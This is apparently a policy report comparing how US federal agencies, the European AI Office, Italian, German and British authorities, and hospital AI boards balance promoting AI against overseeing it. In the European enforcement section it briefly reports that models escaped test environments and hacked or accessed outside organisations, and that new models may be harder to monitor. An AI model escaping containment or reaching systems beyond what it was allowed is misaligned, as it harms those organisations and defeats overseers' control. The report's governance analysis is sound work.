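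That reasoning is sound if officials check the AI's work afresh. But a manager with 400 applications and an AI ranking may read only the top 20, and the other 380 people would then lose out because of the ranking. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, welcomed the clear instructions but found this part of the guidance the most striking, because AI summaries and recommendations are likely to influence who gets a job. The personnel office's chief information officer said the aim was to help "overly cautious" agencies. If that is right, some agencies had been applying the label too widely and putting caution ahead of promoting AI.

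Much of national security agencies' AI falls outside M-25-21. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 pressed these agencies to work more closely with AI companies and told them to protect advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

### Innocent explanations

Correcting labels can be good oversight. The Energy Department's office assistants probably did not belong in the high-impact category, and agencies that labelled too many uses in 2024 would naturally remove more labels than they added. This explanation is most convincing where officials gave a reason. It doesn't account for the traveller identity app, for which the border agency published no reason, or for the scholarship essays.

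The government also shut down for 43 days in autumn 2025, after Congress failed to agree on funding, and the Office of Management and Budget postponed the publication of inventories from December to late January. A second, partial shutdown had affected Homeland Security for more than 50 days when the April deadline arrived. The shutdowns probably explain some of the missing paperwork. But the April deadline did not move, and Darrell West of Brookings, a policy research institute, told FedScoop that a shutdown did not excuse agencies from legal obligations they had long known about. Agencies had been working on similar safeguards since March 2024.

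A shortage of staff is the most persuasive of these explanations. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI posts between the start of 2025 and March 2026. Cuts to the federal workforce in early 2025 fell heavily on recent recruits, who were easier to dismiss, and many of the government's AI specialists had been hired the year before. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT security manager at the Department of Agriculture, said that cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human checking AI's work (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI systems to have minimal privileges and continuous monitoring instead. An adviser at the border agency said at the same conference that humans should stay involved.

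A staff shortage can explain why an agency didn't finish its safeguards, but under M-25-21 the agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks them. If a short-staffed agency kept such a system running, someone had in effect decided that using AI mattered more than checking it, perhaps without discussing the choice.

The Small Business Administration had neither a finished AI strategy, which would promote AI, nor a process for labelling risky uses, so it was neglecting both promotion and oversight. This fits Carrigan's finding that combined agencies tend to do both of their jobs about equally badly. But the agency's fraud pilot went ahead anyway. When an agency neglects both jobs, AI still spreads without oversight, because the agency can buy and use software without an AI strategy but cannot protect people from a system's mistakes unless somebody checks it.

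### Which job the record favours

Promotion of AI has outweighed oversight, most clearly in the rules. The White House described chief AI officers as advocates, the Office of Management and Budget gave the same officers control over pilots and waivers, and independent reviewers can only advise. However, the administration kept most of the safeguards in M-24-10, so it did not abandon oversight.

The evidence about what agencies did is weaker but mostly supports the same conclusion. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards, including cases where an agency listed a safeguard as in progress. Most of those entries date from before the April deadline, when agencies were still allowed to have incomplete safeguards, but they show that agencies usually deployed systems before completing the safeguards.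 Agencies that missed the deadline have faced no publicly known penalty.

Other evidence suggests that the advocates of AI do not always get their way. Veterans Affairs, which had almost half of all high-impact uses, met the deadline and pulled back four systems. Agencies kept the stricter label on 85% of the matched uses that had it in 2024. Brookings also found that a culture of caution still slows the adoption of AI in many agencies.

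The inventories also omit proposals that an agency refused before development began, so a strict chief AI officer could look much like a lenient one. About 9% of the listed uses are retired, but agencies rarely say why. Some withdrawals are unrelated to safety checks. After the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to stop using the company's software, according to Government Executive. At least 25 listed uses involved Anthropic's model Claude.

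The record cannot establish that combining the jobs caused the neglect of oversight, because every agency's chief AI officer has both duties and there are no agencies with separate officers for comparison. The administration also wanted faster adoption, cut staff and wrote the narrower test for risky uses, and a separate safety officer would have faced the same pressures. Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security had the same structure and deadline, so the difference between them suggests that an agency's mission and leadership matter a good deal. Veterans Affairs was already used to checking medical technology before its doctors relied on it.

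## The European AI Office and other government AI bodies

The European AI Office divides the jobs of promoting and policing AI among several units, while an American chief AI officer does both. The Office also regulates private companies, including the American firms that build the most advanced models, whereas a chief AI officer mostly checks systems that their own agency uses.

### Six units under one director

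The Office is part of the European Commission, the European Union's executive, and works under the annual plan of the Commission's digital department. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Office is not a legally independent body, although the range of its tasks gives it some freedom in practice. The Office investigates companies and prepares decisions, but the Commission makes the final decisions. A disagreement between units therefore goes first to the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli. It can then go to the head of the department, then to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, and finally to the full Commission.

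The European Commission lists six units. EUbusiness describes the work of the main promoting units as the Commission announced it in 2024.

| Unit | Main work |
|---|---|
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Funds research and new uses of generative AI |
| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | Encourages firms to adopt AI, mainly through a network of innovation hubs |
| AI for Societal Good | Runs international projects, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis |
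| AI in Health and Life Science | Supports AI in medicine and biology |
| Regulation and Compliance | Helps write and enforce the rules of the AI Act |
| AI Safety | Tests the most capable models and studies their risks |

The Office's web page lists more than 125 staff. By July 2026 the Office had 145, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). About half the staff therefore worked in the two units that write and enforce rules, and the rest worked in the other four units, in management or as advisers.

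The Office's work promoting AI and its work policing AI still overlap in several places. Under the founding decision, the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, a fund for spreading digital technology, pays for the Office's operations. The Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, works on "innovation and adoption" as well as model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

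Carrigan found that American agencies struggled most when they had to support and restrain the same people or firms. By that measure, the Office's conflict is milder than it looks from its list of units. Its support goes largely to European researchers, start-ups and smaller firms, while the companies it is known to have questioned are large American ones. But the two groups overlap, because the Office must regulate the models made by the French company Mistral, and European leaders would like Mistral to succeed.

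The Office's two jobs could also conflict over an American model. Suppose the safety unit finds that a popular model can help criminals break into hospital networks, and its maker needs three months to fix the problem. 400 European start-ups have built products on the model with the innovation unit's encouragement. Taking the model off the market until then would protect the hospitals but might bankrupt some of the start-ups. The Office would have to advise the Commission on which matters more.

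Supporters of the arrangement can argue that the unit helping those start-ups knows which products depend on the model, so the Office can judge the harm a withdrawal would do better than a separate regulator could. Virkkunen has also argued that regulation builds the trust innovation depends on, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is often true over several years, but it is less useful for deciding what to do in the three months when the start-ups need the model and the hospitals need protection from it.

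The arrangement also has a legal argument in its favor. Since 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the Commission can hand to outside agencies, so a separate European AI regulator would need careful design. The EU could still create one, as it did with its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which is due to supervise some financial firms directly from 2028.

### Powers over model makers

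The AI Act sets special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies can build into many products. Their makers must document how the models work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

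These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that escalate in steps. The Office starts by demanding documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint outside experts and demand access, including to source code. It can then require the company to obey the rules or reduce the risk. In the most serious cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

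The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The same limit applies if the company ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model.

Before the Office evaluates a model or orders changes, it can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company promises to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to competition law, in which firms often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. A binding promise may remove a danger much faster than years of litigation would, but a vague one would let the Office show a result without requiring much of the company.

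The scientific panel adds some independent review. The Commission appoints its 60 members for renewable two-year terms, and they have published declarations of their interests. The panel's warnings can lead to an evaluation, but the panel cannot order one.

### Why the record before August 2026 proves little

The Office issued no fines in its first two and a half years because it had no power to fine model makers. In May 2026 European officials were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, but they could not make the company give them access. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would get access, if needed, once the Office's powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. OpenAI did give the Commission access to one of its new models.

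In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. The case concerned sexually explicit images linked to X's AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation suggests that the Commission was willing to act on AI when it could, but it is only indirect evidence about the AI Office, because a different team in the same digital department enforces the Digital Services Act.

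Lawmakers wrote the year-long gap between the duties and the Office's powers into the Act in 2024, so the gap does not show that officials put promotion first. During that year the Office wrote guidance and a voluntary code of practice with companies and experts. Mätzler, who represents model makers, calls its supervision in this period very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That could describe a regulator that was too close to the industry, or one that could do little except cooperate.

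### The first four months of enforcement

The powers arrived at an awkward time. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 31 July Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

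The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The requests went to more than 30 companies and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). They come before any formal investigation.

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Both had already volunteered documents that the Office judged insufficient. Meta, which has refused to sign the code of practice, reportedly received questions too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission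 also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By late November the Commission had not announced any fine or any restriction on a model. Its earlier enforcement against online platforms was no faster. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal case, against X, within months. The first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025. Four months of questions about AI models could equally be part of a serious investigation or of one that ends without action.

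Some members of the European Parliament already think the pace is too slow. Axel Voss, a German conservative from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, said enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit a technology changing so quickly. Two other members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also argues that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, so the EU should be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

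#### Too few people or too little law

Sources disagree about the size of the safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 people, and Soares gives 38. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the unit had more than 40. Together, the safety and compliance units had only about 72 people to handle answers from more than 30 companies and help 27 countries apply the Act.

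Voss had argued that the two units needed at least 200 staff. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office was gaining 38 people. But Soares found that the Commission had only proposed these posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The European AI Office struggles to hire partly because its pay, though good by the standards of most European jobs, is far below what leading AI companies offer. It also recruits only EU citizens, is under pressure to balance nationalities and takes months to appoint anyone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). A separate regulator that followed the same staff rules would have the same trouble.

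The law may also limit what the Office can do about the summer's incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model's release, and some lawyers say this exemption covers the escapes. The exemption should be weaker if a company was testing a model that it already sold. Virkkunen maintains that the Act is sufficient. According to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), other politicians, including Voss and the Italian member Brando Benifei, see a gap. Benifei also wants new rules on who must pay when AI causes harm, since the Commission withdrew an earlier proposal on the subject.

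These obstacles fit the argument that money and legal powers matter more than structure. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article, the newspaper interviewed more than 20 people and found that fears about European competitiveness had slowed the Act and that shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Nobody has shown that the Office's promoting units blocked an action that its safety unit wanted, though such a clash might leave no public trace.

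Trade could also affect enforcement. The Commission negotiates trade with the United States, whose companies make most of the leading models. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a competition law for digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of serious consequences. An independent AI regulator would not have to weigh that threat against its other responsibilities. Still, the Commission decided to fine Google despite long-standing American complaints about its digital rules.

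### The law that postponed the high-risk rules

The clearest sign of promotion prevailing in Brussels is the decision to postpone part of the AI Act. The Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including those used in hiring, education, policing, border control and essential services. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these rules as part of a package called the AI omnibus, and the Council, which represents the national governments, gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*.

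| High-risk AI | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as machinery | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Suppose a company starts selling software in September 2026 that ranks job applicants and wrongly marks down people who took time off to care for a relative. The original timetable would have required the company to look for such errors before selling the software, but the delay postpones that duty until December 2027, although existing discrimination and privacy laws still apply. The original Act also exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules began, unless their makers later changed them significantly, so a later start can leave more systems permanently outside the rules.

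Supporters of the postponement say the rules were not ready. The Act relies on technical standards to define, for example, adequate testing, and the standards bodies had not finished them. Without these standards, a careful firm might spend heavily on the wrong tests, and a careless one might claim its own tests were good enough. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* reports that the responsible committees backed the delay by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions.

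That is a good reason for some delay, but the Act also lets the Commission write its own technical specifications when standards are late. The Commission originally proposed tying the rules' start date to when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the listed uses. The Parliament preferred fixed dates, which make planning easier and prevent further arguments about whether the standards are ready. But it chose the latest dates in the proposal, so the rules cannot start early even if the standards are finished in time.

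The AI Office's web page lists the omnibus among initiatives to promote the development and adoption of AI, alongside funding programmes and a strategy for getting more firms to use AI. It describes the aim of the omnibus as keeping the rules clear, simple and friendly to innovation. A heading on a web page is weak evidence of how officials make decisions, but it suggests that the Office sees delaying the rules as part of its promotion work.

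The omnibus also strengthened oversight, although it included a long delay for rules that affect far more companies. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. It also gives the AI Office direct supervision of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms.

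A separate safety agency could not have stopped the postponement, since the Parliament and the national governments voted for it, but it could have published its own assessment of who would go unprotected in the meantime. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which proposed the delay, so it could not easily object in public.

### National authorities that also coach companies

EU countries enforce most of the Act's rules for AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models. Each must have a market surveillance authority, which checks systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess some systems before they go on sale. Countries had to name these authorities by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's public list gave contact points for only eight of the 27, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). As in the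 AI Office's first year, little enforcement by a country could mean that it favours promoting AI or that it has not finished setting up an enforcer.

The Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently, impartially and without bias. It also requires countries to provide regulatory sandboxes, supervised environments where companies can develop and test AI systems with advice from officials. Sandboxes are meant partly to help firms innovate and reach the market, so the Act gives national authorities a dual mandate too. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues class market surveillance authorities as both enforcers and advisers.

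Suppose a start-up uses a sandbox to develop software for ranking job applicants, with six months of official advice. At the end it receives a report on its work there, which the authorities must count in the product's favour when they assess it. A year later, a rejected applicant complains that the software penalises career breaks. If the authority that gave the advice investigates, ruling against the company may also mean finding fault with its own advice. The Act also protects the company from fines if it followed the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, though it would still have to compensate people it had harmed.

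Advocates of sandboxes say that inspectors who watch engineers at work learn what goes wrong and can correct it before anyone gets hurt. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that officials and developers need this contact to work out what the Act's abstract requirements mean in practice. The authority can also stop a test if it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce. A country could keep these benefits by barring officials who advise a company from investigating it.

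The European Data Protection Supervisor (2026), which enforces the AI Act for AI that EU institutions use, has been considering formal rules for cooperation between its privacy and AI roles. It calls these roles a dual mandate, although both are forms of oversight. If it needs such rules for two kinds of oversight, an authority that also runs a sandbox has at least as much reason to adopt them.

### Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom

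National governments have divided the work in different ways.

| Country | Promotion | Oversight | Who settles a clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Mainly the digital agency | Mainly the cybersecurity agency | The prime minister's office |
| Germany | Government ministries, with advice and sandboxes from the network regulator | Mainly the network regulator | Usually the regulator's president |
| United Kingdom | The technology department | Existing regulators, with the AI Security Institute testing advanced models | Ministers, except where a regulator has its own legal powers |

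#### Italy

Italy comes closest to fully separating the promotion of AI from its policing. Under its AI law, in force since October 2025, the Agency for Digital Italy promotes AI and acts as notifying authority, while the National Cybersecurity Agency carries out inspections and imposes penalties. The inspectors therefore do not have to show that more people are using AI, and their agency already enforces security rules against companies.

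The division has exceptions. The cybersecurity agency must also promote AI for cybersecurity, and the two agencies run sandboxes together. Both also answer to the prime minister's office, where a committee made up of their heads and the head of the government's digital transformation department coordinates them. If the head of the cybersecurity agency wanted to restrict a system that the other two members favoured, they would be in the minority.

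Italy's data protection authority had asked for the job itself, arguing that its independence from the government and its experience with fundamental rights made it the natural choice. A cybersecurity agency knows how attackers break into software, but secure software can still reject applicants unfairly. The government's choice of a cybersecurity agency does have a practical advantage, because security inspectors can examine source code and test systems, which few people in privacy offices can do.

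#### Germany

Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. The digital ministry published the government's bill in September 2025, under a title that translates as the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act. The bill would have the agency check AI systems, advise companies and set up a sandbox. Existing regulators would remain responsible for AI in their own fields, such as medical devices and banking. Since July 2025, the agency has also run a help desk that answers firms' questions about the AI Act.

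The defence of using the Network Agency is that Germany gets a regulator with experienced lawyers and engineers without waiting for a new one. The agency has long experience of making powerful companies treat smaller rivals fairly. A firm that sells AI for several industries would also have one main place to ask questions.

The main criticism concerns independence from politicians. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that German law gave the same agency too little independence in energy regulation, because the government had set detailed rules on matters that EU law reserved for the regulator. Germany later changed its energy law. The AI Act sets a stricter standard of independence for authorities overseeing AI in policing, border control and the courts, which must be as independent as data protection authorities.

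The German bill would create an independent chamber inside the Network Agency to supervise these sensitive uses. This internal separation would protect the decisions most likely to affect a person's liberty. Germany's data protection authorities objected that the job should be theirs, since they already supervise how the police use personal data. Officials checking less sensitive systems, including most of those that companies sell to each other, would lack the chamber's protection and would work for the organisation that also runs the help desk.

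According to Bertuzzi's *Can EU plans to centralize AI law enforcement endure pushback* (2026), Italy and Germany were among the countries that resisted the plan to move more enforcement to the AI Office, saying it would undermine national regulators. Central enforcement would make it harder for a country to treat its own companies leniently, but it would also concentrate decisions in an institution that also promotes AI.

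#### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, promotes and tests AI through one ministry but leaves enforcement to other bodies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is responsible for a 2025 plan to increase the use of AI across the economy and public services. It also houses the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make them safer. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Existing bodies, such as the medicines and privacy regulators, handle enforcement under their own laws.

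The lack of an enforcement role seems to have helped the institute grow. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, including around 90 technical specialists, according to Transformer. That was more than the entire European AI Office had a year later. The institute could pay more than most civil service jobs and hire from almost any country, and it began with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's budget. Companies may also speak more openly to researchers who cannot fine them.

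That openness depends on the companies' consent. A company can decline to answer the institute's questions, whereas the European AI Office can now fine companies that refuse to answer its questions. The institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but the government would need some other law to act on the warning.

Being part of the department also exposes the institute to the department's other goals. In February 2025 the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. On the same day the department announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so the department was seeking help from a company whose products it was also checking.

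No public evidence shows that the agreement led the institute to soften a test. The institute's defenders can argue that it publishes much of its research, so outsiders could more easily notice a sudden change in its standards, and that security experts have more influence when they work beside the officials who buy AI for the government. But the institute decides which results to publish, and ministers decide its priorities and budget, so outsiders would find it harder to notice if it never ran a particular test.

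Many existing British regulators also have a legal duty to consider economic growth when they make decisions, and a 2025 law requires the privacy regulator to consider innovation and competition as well. These duties are weaker than a duty to promote AI, since a regulator can consider growth and still decide against it. The 2025 plan went further and recommended that every regulator report annually on how it had enabled growth through AI. If regulators have to report this but not the harm they prevented, the multitask model predicts that they will spend more time on growth.

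## Hospital AI governance boards

A hospital can refuse to buy a company's software, but it cannot fine the company, as the European Commission can. Hospital AI boards are strongest when deciding whether to buy a tool. Most evidence that boards reject tools comes from contract negotiations, and most evidence that they neglect tools comes from the years after the tools go into use.

### From request to approval

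Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has published more than most about how its board works. A cardiologist there who wants software to predict which heart patients will soon need to return to hospital must first register it. Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke* applies this rule to every algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple formulas that doctors drew up from experience.

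According to Duke Health, the software then goes through checkpoints for design, testing, demonstration and deployment. Three subcommittees, for regulation, evaluation and implementation, support the main committee. Oversight begins while a team is still developing an algorithm and lasts as long as doctors use it, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. The committee was overseeing 52 algorithms when its members described the process in 2022.

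*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a newer Duke system that uses a language model to search and summarise patient records. Staff can save an instruction they often use as a "SmartTask", and the requirements increase with the number of users. Clinicians may use their own SmartTasks if they review the answer every time. Before a group of about 6 to 20 colleagues can use one, a local team must evaluate at least 30 runs for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, and send the results to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation. Use across the whole health system requires formal approval and continuing automated checks. Only two tasks had completed that last stage, perhaps because the standard is strict or because few people wanted to share their tasks more widely.

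Thirty runs will catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a task makes a serious mistake once in 20 runs, 30 runs have about a one in five chance of missing it. If it makes one in 100 runs, the chance is about three in four. The checks after launch are therefore important. Scout helps by logging every run, so staff can trace who used a task that turns out to be faulty.

Stanford Health Care, in California, separates the people who assess a tool from the people who decide whether to use it. Proposals go through a single process, which Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* describes as a response to an endless supply of products. Staff first decide whether a proposal needs a full assessment. Stanford's Nigam Shah gave AI transcription of a Zoom meeting as an example that would not need one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's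 *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*. The full assessment estimates how useful the tool would be, checks whether the hospital could afford it and run it on its computer systems, and recommends a monitoring plan.

At Stanford, an ethics team reports on the risks that AI tools pose to patients and staff. Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process* explains that the team sends its recommendations to the Data Science Executive Committee, which makes the decision. The team sometimes helps the hospital reject a tool because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits or because the benefits are too small to justify the cost. Stanford staff described putting six tools through the full assessment, two of which had moved on to planning and implementation when the staff published their account. The hospital may have refused, postponed or lost interest in the other four.

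Stanford's ethics team, like the independent reviewers in US federal agencies, cannot veto a tool. But the team's report goes to a committee, so an executive who wanted to ignore it would have to persuade colleagues who had also read it.

### Who sits on the board and who chairs it

Most boards include doctors, computing staff, lawyers and privacy officers. At Duke, the co-chairs are the medical school's vice dean for data science and the chief quality officer of the unit that runs the health system's technology, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*. Neither is the chief information officer, the executive who usually buys a hospital's software, but the vice dean still has a professional interest in seeing data science succeed.

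Executives have more influence at Mass General Brigham, a large hospital system in Massachusetts. TechTarget's *How health systems are facilitating AI governance* reports that the hospital system's AI steering committee includes leaders from the digital, operations, quality and safety, compliance and finance teams. The committee answers to Digital Trust, a body that oversees all the system's digital priorities and includes the chief financial, operating and information officers. If the quality and safety leader objected to a tool and the committee could not agree, Digital Trust's executives would presumably decide. Jane Moran, the chief information and digital officer, described the system's method of evaluating AI as "safely maximizing the potential of AI technologies".

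Some committees began as a way to promote AI. *Ambient AI Governance and Implementation* describes a hospital, which it calls RH, whose leaders formed a committee to explore opportunities for AI in patient care and then had it write the safeguards too. Its members included the chief information officer, the privacy officer, lawyers and a data scientist, but no nurse or patient. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, according to TechTarget, the committees include early adopters of AI who expressed interest in joining. These members know the tools well, but a board that relies on them may hear too little from sceptics.

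The choice of chair matters most when a purchase goes wrong. Suppose a chief information officer who chairs the AI board signs a three-year, $3 million contract for software that predicts which patients will fall. After a year, nurses report that the software often misses patients who use walking frames. If the board withdraws it, the hospital must still pay the remaining $2 million, and the chair has to explain the purchase to the chief executive. If the board asks the vendor for improvements and agrees to review the software in six months, the chair avoids that conversation. The chair would not need to overrule anyone to get this delay, because chairs usually set the agenda and decide how long discussions last.

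A board chair who buys the hospital's AI tools knows what the contracts allow and can threaten to take the hospital's business elsewhere, which may get a fault repaired faster than a warning from an ethicist. Hospitals could keep these advantages by making the buyer a member of the board and having someone from patient safety chair it.

Rob Allen, chief executive of Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Utah, made AI part of the duties of every existing committee of the system's governing board, which has no standalone AI committee. Teams within each area of work prioritise, evaluate, approve and introduce AI tools, and aim to go from an idea to a decision within 30 days, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. A quick decision gives staff less reason to use unapproved AI tools. But the same team chooses a tool, looks for its risks and puts it into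 use, and failing to meet the 30-day target is much easier to notice than overlooking a risk.

### CommonSpirit drops a supplier

CommonSpirit Health, a Catholic system of about 150 hospitals, had a contract for an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. During renegotiation, the supplier could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements on the use of patient data, so a 25-member committee that reviews the hospitals' use of data and AI dropped it. Daniel Barchi, CommonSpirit's chief information officer, described the decision at an American Hospital Association conference.

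Several things made this refusal easier than most. The committee had a clear requirement that the supplier would either accept or reject. Deciding whether the notes were accurate enough would have taken months of testing, and the members could have disagreed about the results. CommonSpirit was also still negotiating, so it could walk away without breaking a contract, and few suppliers want to lose a customer with 150 hospitals.

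Other companies sell AI scribes, so CommonSpirit could drop this one without giving up the technology. The committee's jobs of promoting and policing AI therefore barely conflicted. If a committee refused the only tool of its kind while doctors were asking for it, that would be stronger evidence that oversight can override promotion.

The committee's make-up probably helped too. *What's Holding AI Back?* (Wicklund, 2025) reports that the committee includes ethicists, nurses, lawyers and cybersecurity staff, and meets every two weeks. Many of them gain little from a launch. Privacy also mattered in cases other than the scribe. Anita Ho, a vice president of ethics at CommonSpirit, said that reviews had brought some negotiations with vendors to "a complete stop" over privacy concerns and other threats to human dignity, according to Catholic Health World's *CommonSpirit reviews clinical, ethical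 aspects in data and AI decision-making* (2025).

Projects go first to data management and patient advisory councils, then to the committee, and finally to an executive steering committee for information technology. Most of the refusals, perhaps all, come from the middle stage. Technology executives control the last stage and could refuse a tool that the committee had approved. It is less clear whether they could also approve one that it had rejected, and that would be a better test of the committee's power.

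Barchi's support may have mattered most. CommonSpirit's dashboard counts rejected projects as well as active tools, so refusals appear as part of the committee's work. This partly solves the measurement problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. But the dashboard also displays the number 120, which Barchi said was how many people had died in North American hospital car parks and garages in the previous year. It is meant to remind staff that risk is everywhere in healthcare and that AI is not uniquely dangerous, and it encourages the committee to approve more tools.

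By October 2025 CommonSpirit had rejected 15 proposals and was using about 200 tools. By a later count, it had rejected 17 and was using 260. Barchi said the reasons for the first 15 rejections included doubts about clinical benefit, the use of data by outside companies and possible bias.

Barchi told Becker's Hospital Review, in *AI at CommonSpirit*, that saying no "proves that it's a viable and good safety system", but refusals alone don't show how many flawed tools got through. CommonSpirit may also have discouraged weak proposals before the committee counted them. Barchi, the executive who speaks for the committee, also has reason to want more tools, since he put the annual savings from AI and other automation at more than $100 million.

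### What hospitals report about testing

The best national figures come from the American Hospital Association's federally funded survey of hospital technology. ASTP/ONC, the US health department's office for technology policy, analysed the answers for 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals replied, 51% of those surveyed, and the analysts weighted the results to allow for the kinds of hospital that were less likely to answer. The share of hospitals with predictive AI in their patient record systems rose from 66% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. Predictive AI includes traditional statistical models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital.

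Most of the hospitals that used predictive AI said they tested at least some of it:

| Check in 2024 | At least some models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Testing had become more thorough since 2023, when 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. The larger worry is that some respondents did not know, because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person cannot say whether anyone checks the models for bias, the checks are unlikely to affect what the hospital buys or withdraws.

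The same choice of respondent could make the other figures too favourable, because a chief information officer who reports that the hospital tests its AI is often describing their own department's work. The questions are also broad enough that a hospital might answer yes whether it read a vendor's accuracy report or ran the software on its own patients' records. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), a study of the 2023 survey, found that hospitals often do not test models on their own patients' data before using them, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

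In 2024, 74% of hospitals held more than one group or person accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter named four. Hospitals most often named a dedicated committee or task force (66%), followed by department heads (60%) and a designated senior executive (55%). ASTP/ONC compares this shared responsibility to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the models that a bank relies on. The comparison is too generous to hospitals, because bank auditors are supposed to be independent of the people they check, and a department head who asked for a tool or an executive who paid for it is accountable but not independent.

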